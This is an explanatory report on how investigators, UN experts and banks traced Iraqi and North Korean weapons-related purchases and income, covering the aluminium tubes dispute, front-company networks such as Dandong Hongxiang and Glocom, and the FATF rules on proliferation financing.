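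The UN's own inquiry, led by the former US central banker Paul Volcker, published larger totals in 2005. It put oil smuggling outside the programme at $10.99 billion and illicit income from within it at $1.8 billion, according to a summary on ReliefWeb. Together these come to about $12.8 billion, compared with the Survey Group's total of $10.9 billion for all illicit income. The inquiry's final volume, *Report on Programme Manipulation*, found that about 2,200 of the 4,500 companies in the programme had paid surcharges or kickbacks, as Dawn reported. When nearly half the companies are making such payments, a bank cannot identify them by looking for unusual behaviour.

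The Survey Group took its figures from Iraqi ministries and the central bank after the invasion, so the records were mainly useful for measuring the income after the fact. Much of that income had never been secret. The UN sanctions committee "took note" of Jordan's oil imports in 1991 without approving or condemning them, and the press discussed the surcharges while Iraq was collecting them. UN inspectors at the border had orders to check only goods and oil that belonged to the programme.

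Some of the money went to the Military Industrialization Commission, which ran Iraq's arms factories and many of its front companies. Its budget grew from $7.8 million in 1996 to $500 million in 2003. The Iraq Survey Group found that one of the commission's fronts, the Al-Basha'ir Trading Company, appears on hundreds of contracts for weapons and dual-use goods. Iraq never rebuilt its nuclear, chemical and biological programmes, though an analyst who saw this growth had good reason to suspect that it was reviving them.

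### The aluminium tubes

In early 2001, US agencies learned that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes from Hong Kong, according to *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence*, a *New York Times* investigation that PeaceLink reprinted. Authorities intercepted a shipment in Jordan that year, and American analysts obtained samples. The tubes were made of 7075-T6 alloy, measured 81 millimetres across with walls 3.3 millimetres thick, and had an anodised coating, which resists corrosion.

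Investigators therefore had the buyer, the order and the goods themselves. They disagreed about the purpose. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought that Iraq would use the tubes as rotors in gas centrifuges. The Department of Energy, which has the US government's main nuclear expertise, thought they were bodies for the Nasser 81, a small artillery rocket that Iraq had copied from an Italian design called the Medusa. The WMD Commission reviewed most of the arguments:

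| Feature | Case for centrifuges | Case for rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Alloy | Strong enough for a fast rotor | Fourteen countries had used it in rockets, and so had Iraq |
| Size | Similar to two early centrifuge designs | Identical to the tubes in Iraq's existing rockets; narrow and thick-walled for a centrifuge |
| Precision | Finer than rockets seemed to need | Looser than Iraq had required for its earlier centrifuges; engineers who copy a design often ask for too much precision |
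| Price | Up to $17.50 each, supposedly high | An American manufacturer quoted $19.27, without the fine precision |
| Coating | Would protect a rotor from corrosive uranium gas | Corrosion in storage had caused earlier rockets to misfire |

All the agencies agreed that the tubes could be made to work in centrifuges, and the CIA relied heavily on this agreement. But the centrifuges would have been poor, with only a fifth to a quarter of the enrichment capacity of a design that Iraq had tested before 1991. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of them to make one bomb a year, and it was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000, at least ten times as many as Libya ordered from Khan. The Department of Energy pointed out that no country with a secret programme had ever run so many.

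A centrifuge also needs many other parts. If the tubes were rotors, Iraq should have been trying to buy hundreds of thousands of other specific components, but the department's experts saw no sign of this, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Evidence on Iraq's Aluminum Tubes Misrepresented*. Iraq was looking for magnets, balancing machines and machine tools, which a centrifuge plant would need, but these were also dual-use goods, and sources linked the magnets to missiles. The CIA could not meet the experts' objection because it had no list of attempted purchases that made sense only for centrifuges.

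The strongest evidence that the tubes were for rockets was already available. Iraq had declared a stock of more than 65,000 tubes of the same alloy to the UN and the IAEA in 1996, as a declassified note from the US Department of Energy shows. The department had published the dimensions of the Nasser 81's tubes in August 2001. Yet the two main rocket analysts at the National Ground Intelligence Center, the US Army's experts on conventional weapons, did not know those dimensions when the centre judged in September 2002 that the tubes were "highly unlikely" to be for rockets. That judgment made the CIA more confident that they were for centrifuges. The same month, the CIA turned down an officer's proposal to get the Medusa's specifications, on the grounds that it had already decided what the tubes were for.

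Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, and the CIA treated this as a cover story. After that, almost nothing Iraq said or did could count against the centrifuge theory.

The US intelligence agencies issued a joint assessment, the National Intelligence Estimate, in October 2002. Most of them called the tubes "compelling evidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and judged with moderate confidence that it could have a weapon within the decade. The Department of Energy and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the tubes, but the Department of Energy still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding the programme, citing other purchases and reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. According to ISIS (2003), senior officials had spoken publicly about the tubes in early September as if nobody disagreed.

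The uranium reports turned out to be based on forged papers about a supposed sale of 500 tons from Niger. Unlike the papers that front companies forge to hide a purchase, these were forged to make it look as if there had been one. The forger had misspelled words, cited an outdated law and dated a meeting to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The IAEA recognised the forgery as soon as it saw the papers. The US embassy in Rome had received copies in October 2002, but CIA analysts didn't ask for them until months later.

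In March 2003, shortly before the invasion, the head of the IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything but rockets. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, a Senate inquiry concluded in 2004 that the prewar information had pointed to rockets too. The Iraq Survey Group judged rockets the best explanation, and found no programme to design a centrifuge around such tubes. Iraq's purchasing fitted this explanation awkwardly, because just before the war it had accepted lower-quality local tubes for its rockets while still trying to import the precise ones. The group attributed this to bureaucratic inefficiency and engineers' fear of a demanding boss. It also found that Iraq already owned 500 tons of wider aluminium shafts, which would have suited centrifuges better than the tubes, and was using them in its rocket work.

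### How the first error fed the second

According to the WMD Commission, analysts in 2002 remembered how Iraq had fooled them before the surprise of 1991. They were afraid of missing a hidden programme again, so they discounted signs that the tubes were for rockets. Their suspicion is hard to fault, given Iraq's record, but they were wrong to let it decide a technical question that they could have checked.

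The remedies for the two errors conflict. To catch the EMIS programme from its purchases, officials would have had to ask about iron, copper and power supplies that no export list covered. Such checks would also have flagged many ordinary factories, and because secret weapons programmes are rare, most of the alarms would have been false. Investigators can use a looser test only if they have a good way to clear innocent buyers afterwards. For the tubes, that meant finding out who else used them and what Iraq had used such tubes for before.

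The fact that a purchase is illegal doesn't show what the goods are for. Iraq was buying the tubes in breach of UN sanctions and had to declare them whatever their purpose. The resolution 1051 rules presumed that undeclared imports were for banned weapons. This gave Iraq a reason to report its imports, but applying the presumption to the tubes would have wrongly suggested a banned weapon rather than an ordinary artillery rocket. The IAEA's records of Iraq's earlier rockets helped it avoid this mistake. The Army's rocket analysts later said they had never had access to those records.

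## How did UN experts and private analysts trace North Korea's purchases and income?

North Korea expelled the last IAEA inspectors in 2009, and nobody since has had the kind of access that inspectors had in Iraq, where they could walk into a warehouse and read the labels on the packaging. The country also publishes no trade figures, so investigators had to trace its purchases and income from abroad, using company registers, shipping papers, other countries' customs data and whatever governments chose to tell them. They exposed many ships and companies this way, though often years after the trade had begun.

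### What the UN Panel could do

The UN Security Council set up a Panel of Experts on North Korea in 2009, after the country's second nuclear test, to help a committee of Council members monitor the sanctions. The Panel had eight experts, including one from each of the Council's five permanent members, and the Council had to renew the Panel's mandate regularly. The Panel investigated suspected violations, published its findings and proposed names for the sanctions list. King's College London noted that the Council often failed to adopt the Panel's recommendations.

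The UN Panel of Experts (2017) could not search buildings or force anyone to answer its letters. Its February 2017 report drew on information from governments, inspections of seized cargo, correspondence with companies, business registers, and commercial databases of trade and shipping. The report's wording gives some idea of how firmly the Panel had established each claim. The Panel generally wrote that it had "determined" or "concluded" something when it had inspected the goods or compared several documents. When a government supplied a contract for North Korean arms sales to Mozambique, the Panel attributed the information to "a Member State" without naming it. Readers could not judge the motives of an unnamed government, but the Panel printed many of the contracts, invoices and waybills in its annexes.

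Many inquiries stalled because a government did not reply. Mozambique, Sudan, Sri Lanka and the Democratic Republic of the Congo had not answered the Panel's questions about arms deals by the time the Panel finished its 2017 report. Russia refused to look into a company because the Panel's letter named nobody on the sanctions list. The Panel also traced a drone that had crashed in South Korea to a Beijing manufacturer, which had sold it in a set of seven. The buyer said it had sold the drones to a middleman, who passed them to a second. The first middleman denied any involvement. China had not told the Panel how the drone got to North Korea.

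The Council created a similar panel for Iran in 2010, on which Brewer served, and closed it in January 2016 when the nuclear deal took effect. UN sanctions never banned Iran's oil exports, so Iran had a large legal income. North Korea had much less to sell, and the UN gradually banned most of its exports, so the experts on North Korea had to spend far more time on how the country earned money.

For coal and iron, the Panel used mirror trade statistics, a method that normally compares one country's recorded exports with its partner's recorded imports. There were no North Korean figures, so the Panel had only the importers' data, but this was enough to show that a ban was failing. In March 2016 the Council prohibited North Korean coal exports, with an exemption for sales that supported ordinary people's livelihoods. From April to November that year, China recorded $761 million of coal imports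 from North Korea, compared with $726 million in the same months of 2015. These figures came from the customs service of China, which was openly allowing the trade. The Panel could not have used them to detect coal that a smuggler had declared as Russian.

### From 39 ships to Dandong Hongxiang

C4ADS, a non-profit research group in Washington, worked with the Asan Institute, a South Korean think tank, to find out how much an outsider could learn from public and commercial records alone. They published the results as *In China's Shadow* (2016).

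The researchers started with 39 cargo ships that the UN Panel or the news service NK News had already linked to North Korea. They looked up each ship's registered owner and managers in Equasis, a public shipping database. Only four of the 39 entries had any information about the beneficial owner. The researchers then pulled the owners' and managers' filings from company registers, noted the directors and shareholders, and searched for every other company those people ran and every ship those companies had. The list grew to 147 ships, 167 people and 248 companies.

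Hong Kong accounted for 160 of the companies. C4ADS warned that this was partly because Hong Kong's register was the easiest to search. Almost a quarter of those that listed their share capital had one Hong Kong dollar, the legal minimum, and many looked like shell companies. Six company-secretary firms, which handle official filings for clients, represented 82 of the 160.

One of the original 39 ships, the Pole Star, belonged to "Hong Xiang 66 (HK) Shipping Ltd". The Hong Kong register had no company of exactly that name, but it had a Hong Xiang 66 (Hong Kong) Shipping Ltd, which the researchers judged to be the same company. Deciding whether differently written names refer to the same company or person is called entity resolution. The register listed the company's sole owner as Ma Xiaohong, a Chinese businesswoman who chaired the Liaoning Hongxiang Group in Dandong, a city on the North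 Korean border.

Her main company, Dandong Hongxiang Industrial Development, was fairly open about its business. The group's website described it as a bridge between North Korea and the world. Customs records showed that between January 2011 and September 2015 the company imported $361 million of goods from North Korea and exported $171 million there, a total of about $532 million. Most of this trade was probably legal. Two shipments worth $253,219 contained aluminium oxide, which can protect gas centrifuges from corrosion but also has many industrial uses. C4ADS could not identify the end user.

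C4ADS had no bank records, so it could show who owned the companies and what they traded but could not follow the payments. US investigators could. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Chinese Nationals and China-Based Company Charged with Using Front Companies*, Hongxiang had worked openly with Korea Kwangson Banking Corporation (KKBC), a North Korean bank, until the US Treasury sanctioned KKBC in August 2009. Ma and three of her managers then allegedly set up or bought front companies to keep KKBC's dollar business going. C4ADS's follow-up study, by Thompson (2017), in *Risky Business*, used US court papers to reconstruct how a purchase worked:

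1. A North Korean organisation ordered goods, and a trade representative abroad agreed the deal with a supplier.
2. The organisation asked KKBC to pay from its account.
3. KKBC passed the request to Hongxiang, which held money for KKBC in Chinese accounts that did not carry KKBC's name.
4. Hongxiang transferred the money to one of its front companies, which paid the supplier.
5. Hongxiang and KKBC recorded the payment in matching ledgers, so no cash had to cross the border.
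6. Hongxiang's own logistics firms carried the goods to North Korea among its ordinary shipments.

A bank in New York that handled the dollars would have seen a company in the British Virgin Islands or the Seychelles paying a manufacturer, but the evidence connecting the payment to North Korea was in the ledgers. Hongxiang also bought a lot of North Korean coal, and Thompson thinks these purchases probably added to the money it held for KKBC. At least 22 of the network's 43 companies and other businesses made dollar payments, together moving nearly $75 million through the US financial system.

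The dates make it doubtful that public records led to the charges, although freekorea.us' *Treasury sanctions, DOJ indicts Chinese for violating N. Korea sanctions*, a blog post, credits C4ADS and the Asan Institute with implicating the company first. A judge signed the criminal complaint on 3 August 2016, but C4ADS dated the study's web page 19 September, a week before the US government unsealed the charges. C4ADS may have shared its findings before publication, since a former member of the UN Panel wrote in the foreword to Thompson's study that the research had helped bring violators to justice. Still, the FBI must have begun its work on the bank accounts some time before August. C4ADS did show that a small team could have found Hongxiang in a few months without secret information, as long as someone gave it a list of suspicious ships to start from.

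The Treasury froze the assets of Hongxiang and the four managers, its first such action against Chinese targets over North Korea sanctions. Prosecutors sued to confiscate the money in 25 Chinese bank accounts. In 2019 a grand jury indicted Ma, the three managers and the company, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Chinese Nationals and Chinese Company Indicted for Conspiracy*. The department announced no arrests either time.

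### From a box of radios to Glocom

The Panel's investigation of Glocom, which sold military radios, began with seized goods. In July 2016 a government that the Panel did not name stopped an air shipment on its way from China to a company in Eritrea. How that government knew to stop it is not public. The Panel's experts opened the 45 boxes and found radios, encrypted microphones, antennas and camouflage rucksacks, some with the label "Glocom". They then worked outwards from the shipment:

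| Evidence | What the Panel learned from it |
|---|---|
| The rucksacks | The stiffening inside was cigarette packaging with Korean writing, next to labels reading "made in DPR Korea" |
| Air waybills | The shipper was Beijing Chengxing Trading |
| Chinese business register and commercial databases | Chengxing's main shareholder was also listed as a director of the firm behind a suspicious cargo for Eritrea, reported in 2012 |
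| Glocom's website | Two Malaysian companies acted for Glocom, one as its contact point and one as the site's registrant |
| An invoice to a Glocom supplier | The address was that of Pan Systems Pyongyang |
| Glocom's stamp and catalogue | The stamp included "NKPY-PAN"; someone had blurred or blacked out Korean characters in the catalogue |
| Travel information | Pan Systems Pyongyang's man in Malaysia had visited Singapore 58 times since 2012 |

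Glocom itself was not on the Malaysian register and had no office at the address it advertised. The Panel concluded that it was a front company for Pan Systems Pyongyang, and that North Korea's main intelligence agency, the Reconnaissance General Bureau, ran Pan Systems Pyongyang. The director of the original Pan Systems, a Singaporean firm, said he had known nothing about the Pyongyang office's activities for ten years, but the Panel found that the Pyongyang office's director had regularly travelled to Singapore and met him.

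Chinese authorities searched their cargo, air transport and customs data for June and July 2016 and found nothing that matched the shipment. Either the papers were false or the boxes had left China under another description. An analyst working from customs data would probably never have noticed the boxes if no country had opened them.

The purchases would not have looked suspicious either, because Pan Systems bought cheap electronic parts, mostly from suppliers in China and Hong Kong, many of whom sold widely available products. The Panel worked out that one radio, which Glocom sold for about $8,000 with accessories, contained five electronic cards worth about $15 in total. Radios were a good source of income for a country under sanctions because the imported parts cost so little compared with the sale price. The Panel could not say how much Glocom had earned from the radios overall.

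Glocom's website went offline soon after the Panel wrote to the Malaysian front companies. Malaysia ended visa-free entry for North Koreans in March 2017, but the US Council on Foreign Relations links that decision to the murder of Kim Jong Un's half-brother in Kuala Lumpur. Glocom kept operating after both events. Two shipments of its radios reached the Ethiopian military in 2022, and by January 2023 it was advertising 15 radio systems online, according to a draft UN report seen by NK News.

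### Was the network small enough to break?

Thompson argued that North Korea's overseas network was "centralized, limited, and vulnerable". He counted 5,233 Chinese companies that traded with North Korea between 2013 and 2016. For comparison, 67,163 Chinese companies exported to South Korea in 2016 alone. The ten largest importers bought just under 30 percent of what North Korea sold to China in 2016, and one of them, Dandong Zhicheng Metallic Material, bought 9 percent.

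The same few people also kept turning up in different cases. Fan Mintian, a Chinese businessman, part-owned the firm that operated the Light, a ship the US Navy confronted in 2011 because it suspected the ship was carrying missile parts to Myanmar. In July 2013 Chinpo Shipping, a Singapore firm that handled payments for North Korean clients, tried to send $41,560 to another of Fan's companies, but the American bank Wells Fargo cancelled the payment on compliance grounds. Six days later Panama seized a North Korean ship carrying weapons from Cuba. Chinpo had helped to pay for the ship's passage. In August 2016 Egypt stopped the Jie Shun with about 30,000 rocket-propelled grenades under iron ore, and Fan held one of the ship's key operating documents. He told the Panel that he was only a consultant.

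Thompson also found a connection between the Jie Shun and the coal trade. Sun Sidong, whose company had owned the ship until 2014, ran a trading firm in Dandong. The firm's register entry listed the same email address as Zhicheng's. Thompson noted that a shared address does not prove collusion, since the two firms might have used the same filing agent. He was also cautious about a $790,000 shipment of radio navigation equipment that Sun's firm had sent to North Korea, because the customs code covers car navigation systems as well as parts that could guide a missile.

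I would take the low count of companies with some caution as well.

 It comes from declared trade, so it leaves out smugglers, and most of the 5,233 companies were presumably doing nothing illegal.

Thompson suggested that acting against several key people and companies at once could, in theory, bring down the whole system. Nobody has tried this on the scale he had in mind, but the partial attempts were not encouraging. Hongxiang had been one of only two companies among both the top importers and the top exporters from 2013 to 2016. After the US acted against it in September 2016, China's coal imports from North Korea rose, according to the Panel, from $83 million in September to $139 million in November. Higher coal prices may explain some of the increase, but other buyers had evidently taken Hongxiang's place.

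In August 2017 the U.S. Department of Justice (2017) sued to confiscate $4.1 million that Dandong Chengtai, another name for Zhicheng, had sent to a front company. Three years later, RUSI's *The Billion-Dollar Border Town* found that businesses in Dandong were still importing North Korean coal and buying goods to send back (cited in Ridgwell, 2020). The network depended on a few people at any one time, but North Korea could replace them, and China rarely prosecuted them.

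### Stolen cryptocurrency and overseas labour

The UN banned North Korean coal exports outright in 2017, along with most of the country's other large exports. Theft had already become an alternative source of income. In 2016 hackers took $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank, and the US government blamed the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organisation, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2020). In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, a Dubai-based exchange. That is nearly three times the value of all the trade C4ADS found for Hongxiang over almost five years.

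The hackers had broken into the computer of a developer at the company that supplied Bybit's wallet software. They altered what Bybit's staff saw on their screens, so the staff handed over control of the wallet when they approved what looked like a routine transfer. Bybit noticed within hours. The FBI publicly blamed North Korea five days later and listed addresses that held the stolen money.

Investigators could follow the money quickly because cryptocurrencies record transfers on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers. For the main currencies, anyone can read the amount, time, and sending and receiving addresses of each transfer, so investigators don't need a bank to hand over its files. Nobody can change the entries unnoticed. Analysts watched the thieves convert most of the stolen ether into bitcoin and split it among thousands of addresses.

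The ledger does not show who controls an address. Thieves can also use mixers, services that pool many people's coins and pay them out again, which makes it hard to match deposits with withdrawals. Eventually a broker swaps the coins for cash or a bank transfer, and any record of that exchange is private. Bybit's chief executive said in April 2025 that about 69 percent of the stolen money was still traceable and 28 percent had "gone dark". Exchanges and others had frozen less than 4 percent. A blockchain also cannot show what North Korea bought with the proceeds, which matters most for tracing a weapons programme.

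Sending workers abroad is an older source of income, and it leaves different records, such as visas, work permits and payrolls. The host country holds most of these. UN rules required every country to send North Korean workers home by the end of 2019, but many stayed and others have arrived since. Russia has used student visas to disguise workers, according to MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026). Visa records are of little use to outside investigators when the government that keeps them is helping to falsify them.

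### After Russia's veto

In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the Panel's mandate, and the Panel disbanded the following month. Russia said the sanctions were out of date and the Panel had become a tool of the West. The Panel had been investigating Russia's use of North Korean weapons in Ukraine.

Later that year, eleven countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) as a replacement outside the UN. Its members are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The team publishes reports based on its members' own information and on open sources. It says it cannot independently verify everything it takes from the media, but that this material fits what it already knows.

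Neither Russia nor China can close the new team or delay its reports. But the Panel's findings were credible partly because a Russian and a Chinese expert usually had to sign them. All eleven members of the new team support the sanctions, so a government that dislikes a finding can more easily dismiss it as partisan.

The September 2026 report estimates that North Korea has between 35,600 and 101,280 workers in at least 17 countries, and that they earned its government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. Most are in China, which has between 20,000 and 70,000. Russia has 15,000 to 30,000, some of whom build military drones. The North Korean state takes 80 to 90 percent of the workers' wages. The highest estimate of the number of workers is almost three times the lowest, although they live in dormitories and go to building sites and factories every day, so estimates of hidden purchases are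 unlikely to be any more precise.

Before publication, the team told 35 countries that it had evidence of North Korean workers on their territory and gave them a chance to respond. It printed replies that contained substantial new information or described action the country had taken. It also offered to publicise the efforts of any country that later showed it had investigated or sent workers home. The old Panel also wrote to governments, and the new team has no more power than the Panel had to make them answer.

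Hou (2026) reported in *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings* that North Korea called the team a US-backed "ghost group" and its work unlawful interference. In late October the eleven countries and the European Union issued a joint statement supporting the sanctions. North Korea replied that its opponents had no way to prove that sanctions worked, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). This second objection is harder to answer than the first, which does not address whether the workers are there.

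Trade seems to have grown since the Panel closed. A South Korean human rights group and the British research group Data Desk counted large ships in satellite images of five North Korean ports and found 3,756 in 2025, compared with 783 in 2019, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026). It would be wrong to attribute the whole increase to the veto, because the count includes ships with legal cargoes and much else changed between those years, including North Korea's relations with Russia.

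The weapons programme grew while the Panel was still at work. North Korea carried out two nuclear tests in 2016, the year the US charged Hongxiang and the Panel inspected Glocom's radios. In 2017 it tested a much more powerful nuclear device and its first intercontinental missiles. The UN Panel of Experts (2017) wrote that evasion was expanding along with the sanctions. SIPRI's estimate of the country's nuclear arsenal rose from 10–20 warheads in 2017 to about 50 at the start of 2025. Tracing may have slowed the programme or made it more expensive, but nobody has been able to measure this.

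Tracing a component did not necessarily stop North Korea from obtaining more of it. The Panel found British-made pressure transmitters in the debris of a rocket that North Korea launched in 2012, and traced them to a company in Taiwan. In 2016, it found the same model in the debris of another rocket. Those transmitters had gone from the manufacturer's distributor in China to one Beijing company and then to another, which said it had sold them in an electronics market and could not identify the buyer.

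## What does the FATF require, and what do banks detect?

Banks probably handled most of the payments made each time those pressure transmitters changed hands. In nearly every country, banks must freeze the money of people whom the UN has sanctioned over nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The FATF writes the standards behind this requirement. Under these standards, a bank has a fair chance of stopping a sanctioned person who uses his own name, but a much smaller chance of spotting a front company that isn't on a sanctions list.

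### Standards without a treaty

The G7 governments founded the FATF in 1989 to fight money laundering. It took on terrorist financing in 2001 and proliferation financing in 2008 (Arnold, 2026, *Algorithms of Evasion*). The FATF relies on peer evaluation and publicity to get governments to follow its 40 Recommendations, which are not a treaty. It cannot fine a government that ignores them.

In an evaluation, experts from other countries study a country's laws and then visit to question officials and banks. For example, a team from the FATF and its Asia-Pacific partner body visited Canada in November 2025, and the FATF published the results the following year (FATF, 2026). The assessors judge separately whether a country has the right laws and whether those laws work in practice. Nine regional bodies organise the same evaluations for countries that aren't FATF members, so the last round covered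 194 countries and territories.

The FATF can put a country with serious weaknesses on one of two public lists. The milder list is for countries under "increased monitoring". In October 2026 the FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from it, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). The harsher list, often called the black list, contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The FATF asks governments to check business with Myanmar more closely and to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea. For North Korea, these include closing North Korean banks' branches abroad and ending correspondent relationships, in which one bank makes payments on behalf of another.

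National authorities pass the lists on to firms. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, told American banks to consider the October changes when reviewing their procedures. In Hong Kong, the Security Bureau (2026) issued a notice explaining the black list, and the estate agents' regulator posted it on its website. A listing makes foreign banks warier of a country's businesses, which gives its government a reason to pass the laws the FATF wants.

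North Korea has much less to lose. The FATF has called for countermeasures against it since 2011, yet reported in 2025 that the country's links to the international financial system had recently grown. More than 50 representatives of North Korean banks were working abroad in mid-2024, although UN rules require host countries to expel them.

### Recommendation 7 and the later duties

Recommendation 7 requires countries to freeze "without delay" the assets of everyone the UN Security Council has listed over weapons proliferation, and to ensure that nobody provides those people with funds, even indirectly (*Recommendation 7*, CFATF, the FATF's Caribbean partner body).

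Recommendation 7 applies only where the UN Security Council has imposed financial sanctions, whatever a country is buying. UN asset freezes over Iran's nuclear programme lapsed in October 2023, so for almost two years the recommendation applied only to North Korea. The resolutions on Iran came back into force on 27 September 2025, and FATF's *Update Re application of UN Security Council Resolutions related to Iran* confirmed that countries must enforce them again. Pakistan never faced UN financial sanctions, so a bank that handled Khan's early purchases would not have breached Recommendation 7 even if the recommendation had existed then.

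In October 2020 the FATF added a requirement that countries and private firms assess and reduce the risk that someone will breach, evade or fail to apply the Recommendation 7 sanctions (FATF, 2020). Many governments have been slow to do this. Nearly half of the FATF members that answered a questionnaire for its 2025 study did not confirm whether they had any weaknesses that proliferators could exploit, and another six said they had none. Some countries that rated their own weaknesses as low said this was partly because they had found no cases.

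The rules on beneficial ownership come from the wider fight against money laundering. The FATF's Recommendation 24 requires countries to ensure that their authorities can get accurate, up-to-date information on who really owns and controls a company. Recommendation 10 requires banks to identify the beneficial owners of their corporate customers. Both rules matter for sanctions because a freeze also covers assets that a listed person controls through a company. But a bank usually starts from what the customer tells it, and the owner can move the company into a relative's name. In a French case that the FATF describes, the wife of a man who supplied electronics to a Russian company became manager of one of his firms less than a month before the US sanctioned him.

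### What a bank does with a payment

In the invented purchase of the grinding machine, a front company in the Gulf places the order and a shell company on an island pays. Suppose the shell company wires the $800,000 to the manufacturer in Ohio with the reference "spare parts". The island bank has no branch in the United States, so it sends the dollars through a correspondent bank in New York.

All three banks would probably begin with sanctions screening. Software compares the names on the payment with lists of sanctioned people and companies. It has to allow for aliases and different spellings, so it produces some false matches, which staff clear by checking details such as dates of birth and passport numbers. Neither the shell company nor the manufacturer is on a list, so the payment passes.

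Banks also check their customers. When the island bank opened the shell company's account, it asked who owned the company, and the agent gave his cousin's name. The New York bank has never dealt with the shell company and relies on the island bank's checks. The Ohio bank knows the manufacturer well and has no reason to doubt it.

Banks then look for warning signs, usually with software that compares each payment with the customer's normal business. Possible signs include a company that shares its address with several others, or a customer who logs in from a country other than the one on file. A bank that becomes suspicious files a suspicious transaction report with its country's financial intelligence unit, an agency that compares reports from many banks and passes leads to the police.

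| Bank | What it can see | What it probably misses |
|---|---|---|
| The shell company's bank | The account file, with the cousin as owner; all money in and out | The agent behind the cousin; the laboratory |
| The correspondent in New York | Both companies' names, the amount, "spare parts" | Who owns the shell company; the Gulf company that placed the order |
| The manufacturer's bank | A long-standing customer receiving money from abroad | That the invoice names a different company from the payer |

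The best clue is in the last row: the manufacturer invoiced a company in the Gulf but received payment from another on an island. The manufacturer's bank would notice the mismatch only if it asked for the invoice, which it has no routine reason to do in an open-account sale. With a letter of credit, the banks would see the invoice, but they would still need someone who knew what a grinding machine can do.

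A report may not help much even if a bank files one. Many countries do not treat proliferation financing as a crime, so a bank may report a suspicious buyer without mentioning weapons. Nearly a third of countries did not tell the FATF that they used such reports to detect proliferation financing. Firms complained that authorities rarely told them whether their reports had been useful. The Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026) reports that participants at an October 2026 summit said financial intelligence units receive reports they cannot match across borders.

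### Listed names and unlisted fronts

Banks can check for names on a sanctions list, but they may not detect a listed person's transactions quickly. A North Korean diplomat bought a flat in Paris in 2015 and rented it out. The UN listed him in 2017, but he kept receiving the rent through other people's accounts in several countries. A European bank raised the alarm in 2019, and the rent then went into a blocked account.

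North Korea's Foreign Trade Bank, which is also on the UN list, avoided using its own name. In May 2020 US prosecutors unsealed charges against more than 30 people who had allegedly worked for it, many of them in secret branches abroad. They allegedly moved at least $2.5 billion through American correspondent banks, using more than 250 front companies in countries including Austria, China, Kuwait and Thailand. When a trading partner became suspicious of one front, they set up another. Even perfect screening software could have passed nearly all of this money, because each new company had a name that wasn't on a sanctions list. Brewer rated US financial investigators among the best in the world, so banks elsewhere are unlikely to have done much better.

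Brewer wrote in 2018 that most banks relied on screening against the lists, and that regulators generally asked for nothing more. He found very little evidence that banks, apart from possibly a few big international ones, had added checks for signs of proliferation financing.

Banks report more when an authority tells them what to look for. In the French electronics case, the financial intelligence unit sent banks a "call for vigilance" naming the man and his companies, and the banks then filed reports. In 2022, US authorities published a list of goods that Russia was trying to obtain and asked banks to include a specific keyword in any related report. In 2023, they introduced a second keyword for evasion of export controls anywhere in the world. Banks have used the Russia keyword more, mainly because the restrictions on Russia are so broad that a suspicious payment is easier to recognise.

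Bank records can still give new leads to investigators who already have a suspect. In 2017, Canadian police told the country's financial intelligence unit that they suspected an electronics company of shipping controlled circuits. The unit searched its reports and gave the police names they had not known, which led to a new investigation.

### What the 2025 study found

The FATF began its 2025 study after the UN Panel on North Korea closed. Many governments had relied on the Panel's reports for their own risk assessments. The FATF's staff reviewed earlier research, asked governments for cases and invited comments from banks and academics. The study contained 40 case studies and typologies, according to the US Treasury.

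The study sorts evasion techniques into four groups. Evaders hide behind intermediaries such as front companies and brokers, and conceal beneficial owners to get access to banks. They use cryptocurrency and other new technology, as in the Bybit theft. They also exploit shipping, for example by switching off a vessel's tracking signal or transferring cargo between ships at sea. Most schemes combine several of these techniques. Rules on cryptocurrency were especially weak, with three quarters of countries at best partially compliant in April 2024, according to WorldECR's *FATF warns of global gaps in controls against proliferation financing* (2025).

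One of the cases shows how much it helps to see the documents for the goods. In 2021 a company in a free zone in the United Arab Emirates applied for permits to export inverters worth about $25,000. Khan's buyers had sought the same kind of equipment in Britain four decades earlier. The UAE's nuclear regulator noticed that the bill of lading and the sales document listed different sellers and countries of origin. The supposed seller traded mainly in nuts. Investigators visited the applicant's premises and found that it was a front for the real buyer, in a country the FATF does not name. Customs seized the inverters, and the authorities froze three bank accounts containing $9,500.

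This discovery did start with records, but the regulator made it by comparing documents that a bank would probably never have seen. The applicant's request for a permit also helped. In another case from the Emirates, confidential sources first drew attention to five companies dealing with a sanctioned exchange house. Inspectors then found that the companies shared an address and did too little business to explain the sums in their accounts. The authorities froze 42 accounts holding about $18 million.

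Governments chose which cases to submit and could submit only those they had discovered, so the collection can't show what share of proliferation financing is detected, or how often a bank is the first to report it. The FATF says there is no agreed estimate of the total sums involved, and that successful investigations and prosecutions are still rare.

### What the 16 percent means

FATF (2025) reported that only 16 percent of assessed countries had shown high or substantial effectiveness on Immediate Outcome 11, which measures how well a country applies UN financial sanctions over proliferation. The share was 45 percent among the FATF's 38 assessed members and 10 percent among the other 156 countries. Countries did better on their laws, with about 54 percent compliant or largely compliant with Recommendation 7, though only 13 percent were fully compliant.

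For this measure, assessors ask whether a country applies new UN listings promptly, and whether it finds and blocks assets belonging to listed people and those acting for them. They also assess how well banks understand their duties and how well the authorities supervise those banks. A low rating is a good reason to think that a listed North Korean bank could gain access to the country's financial system.

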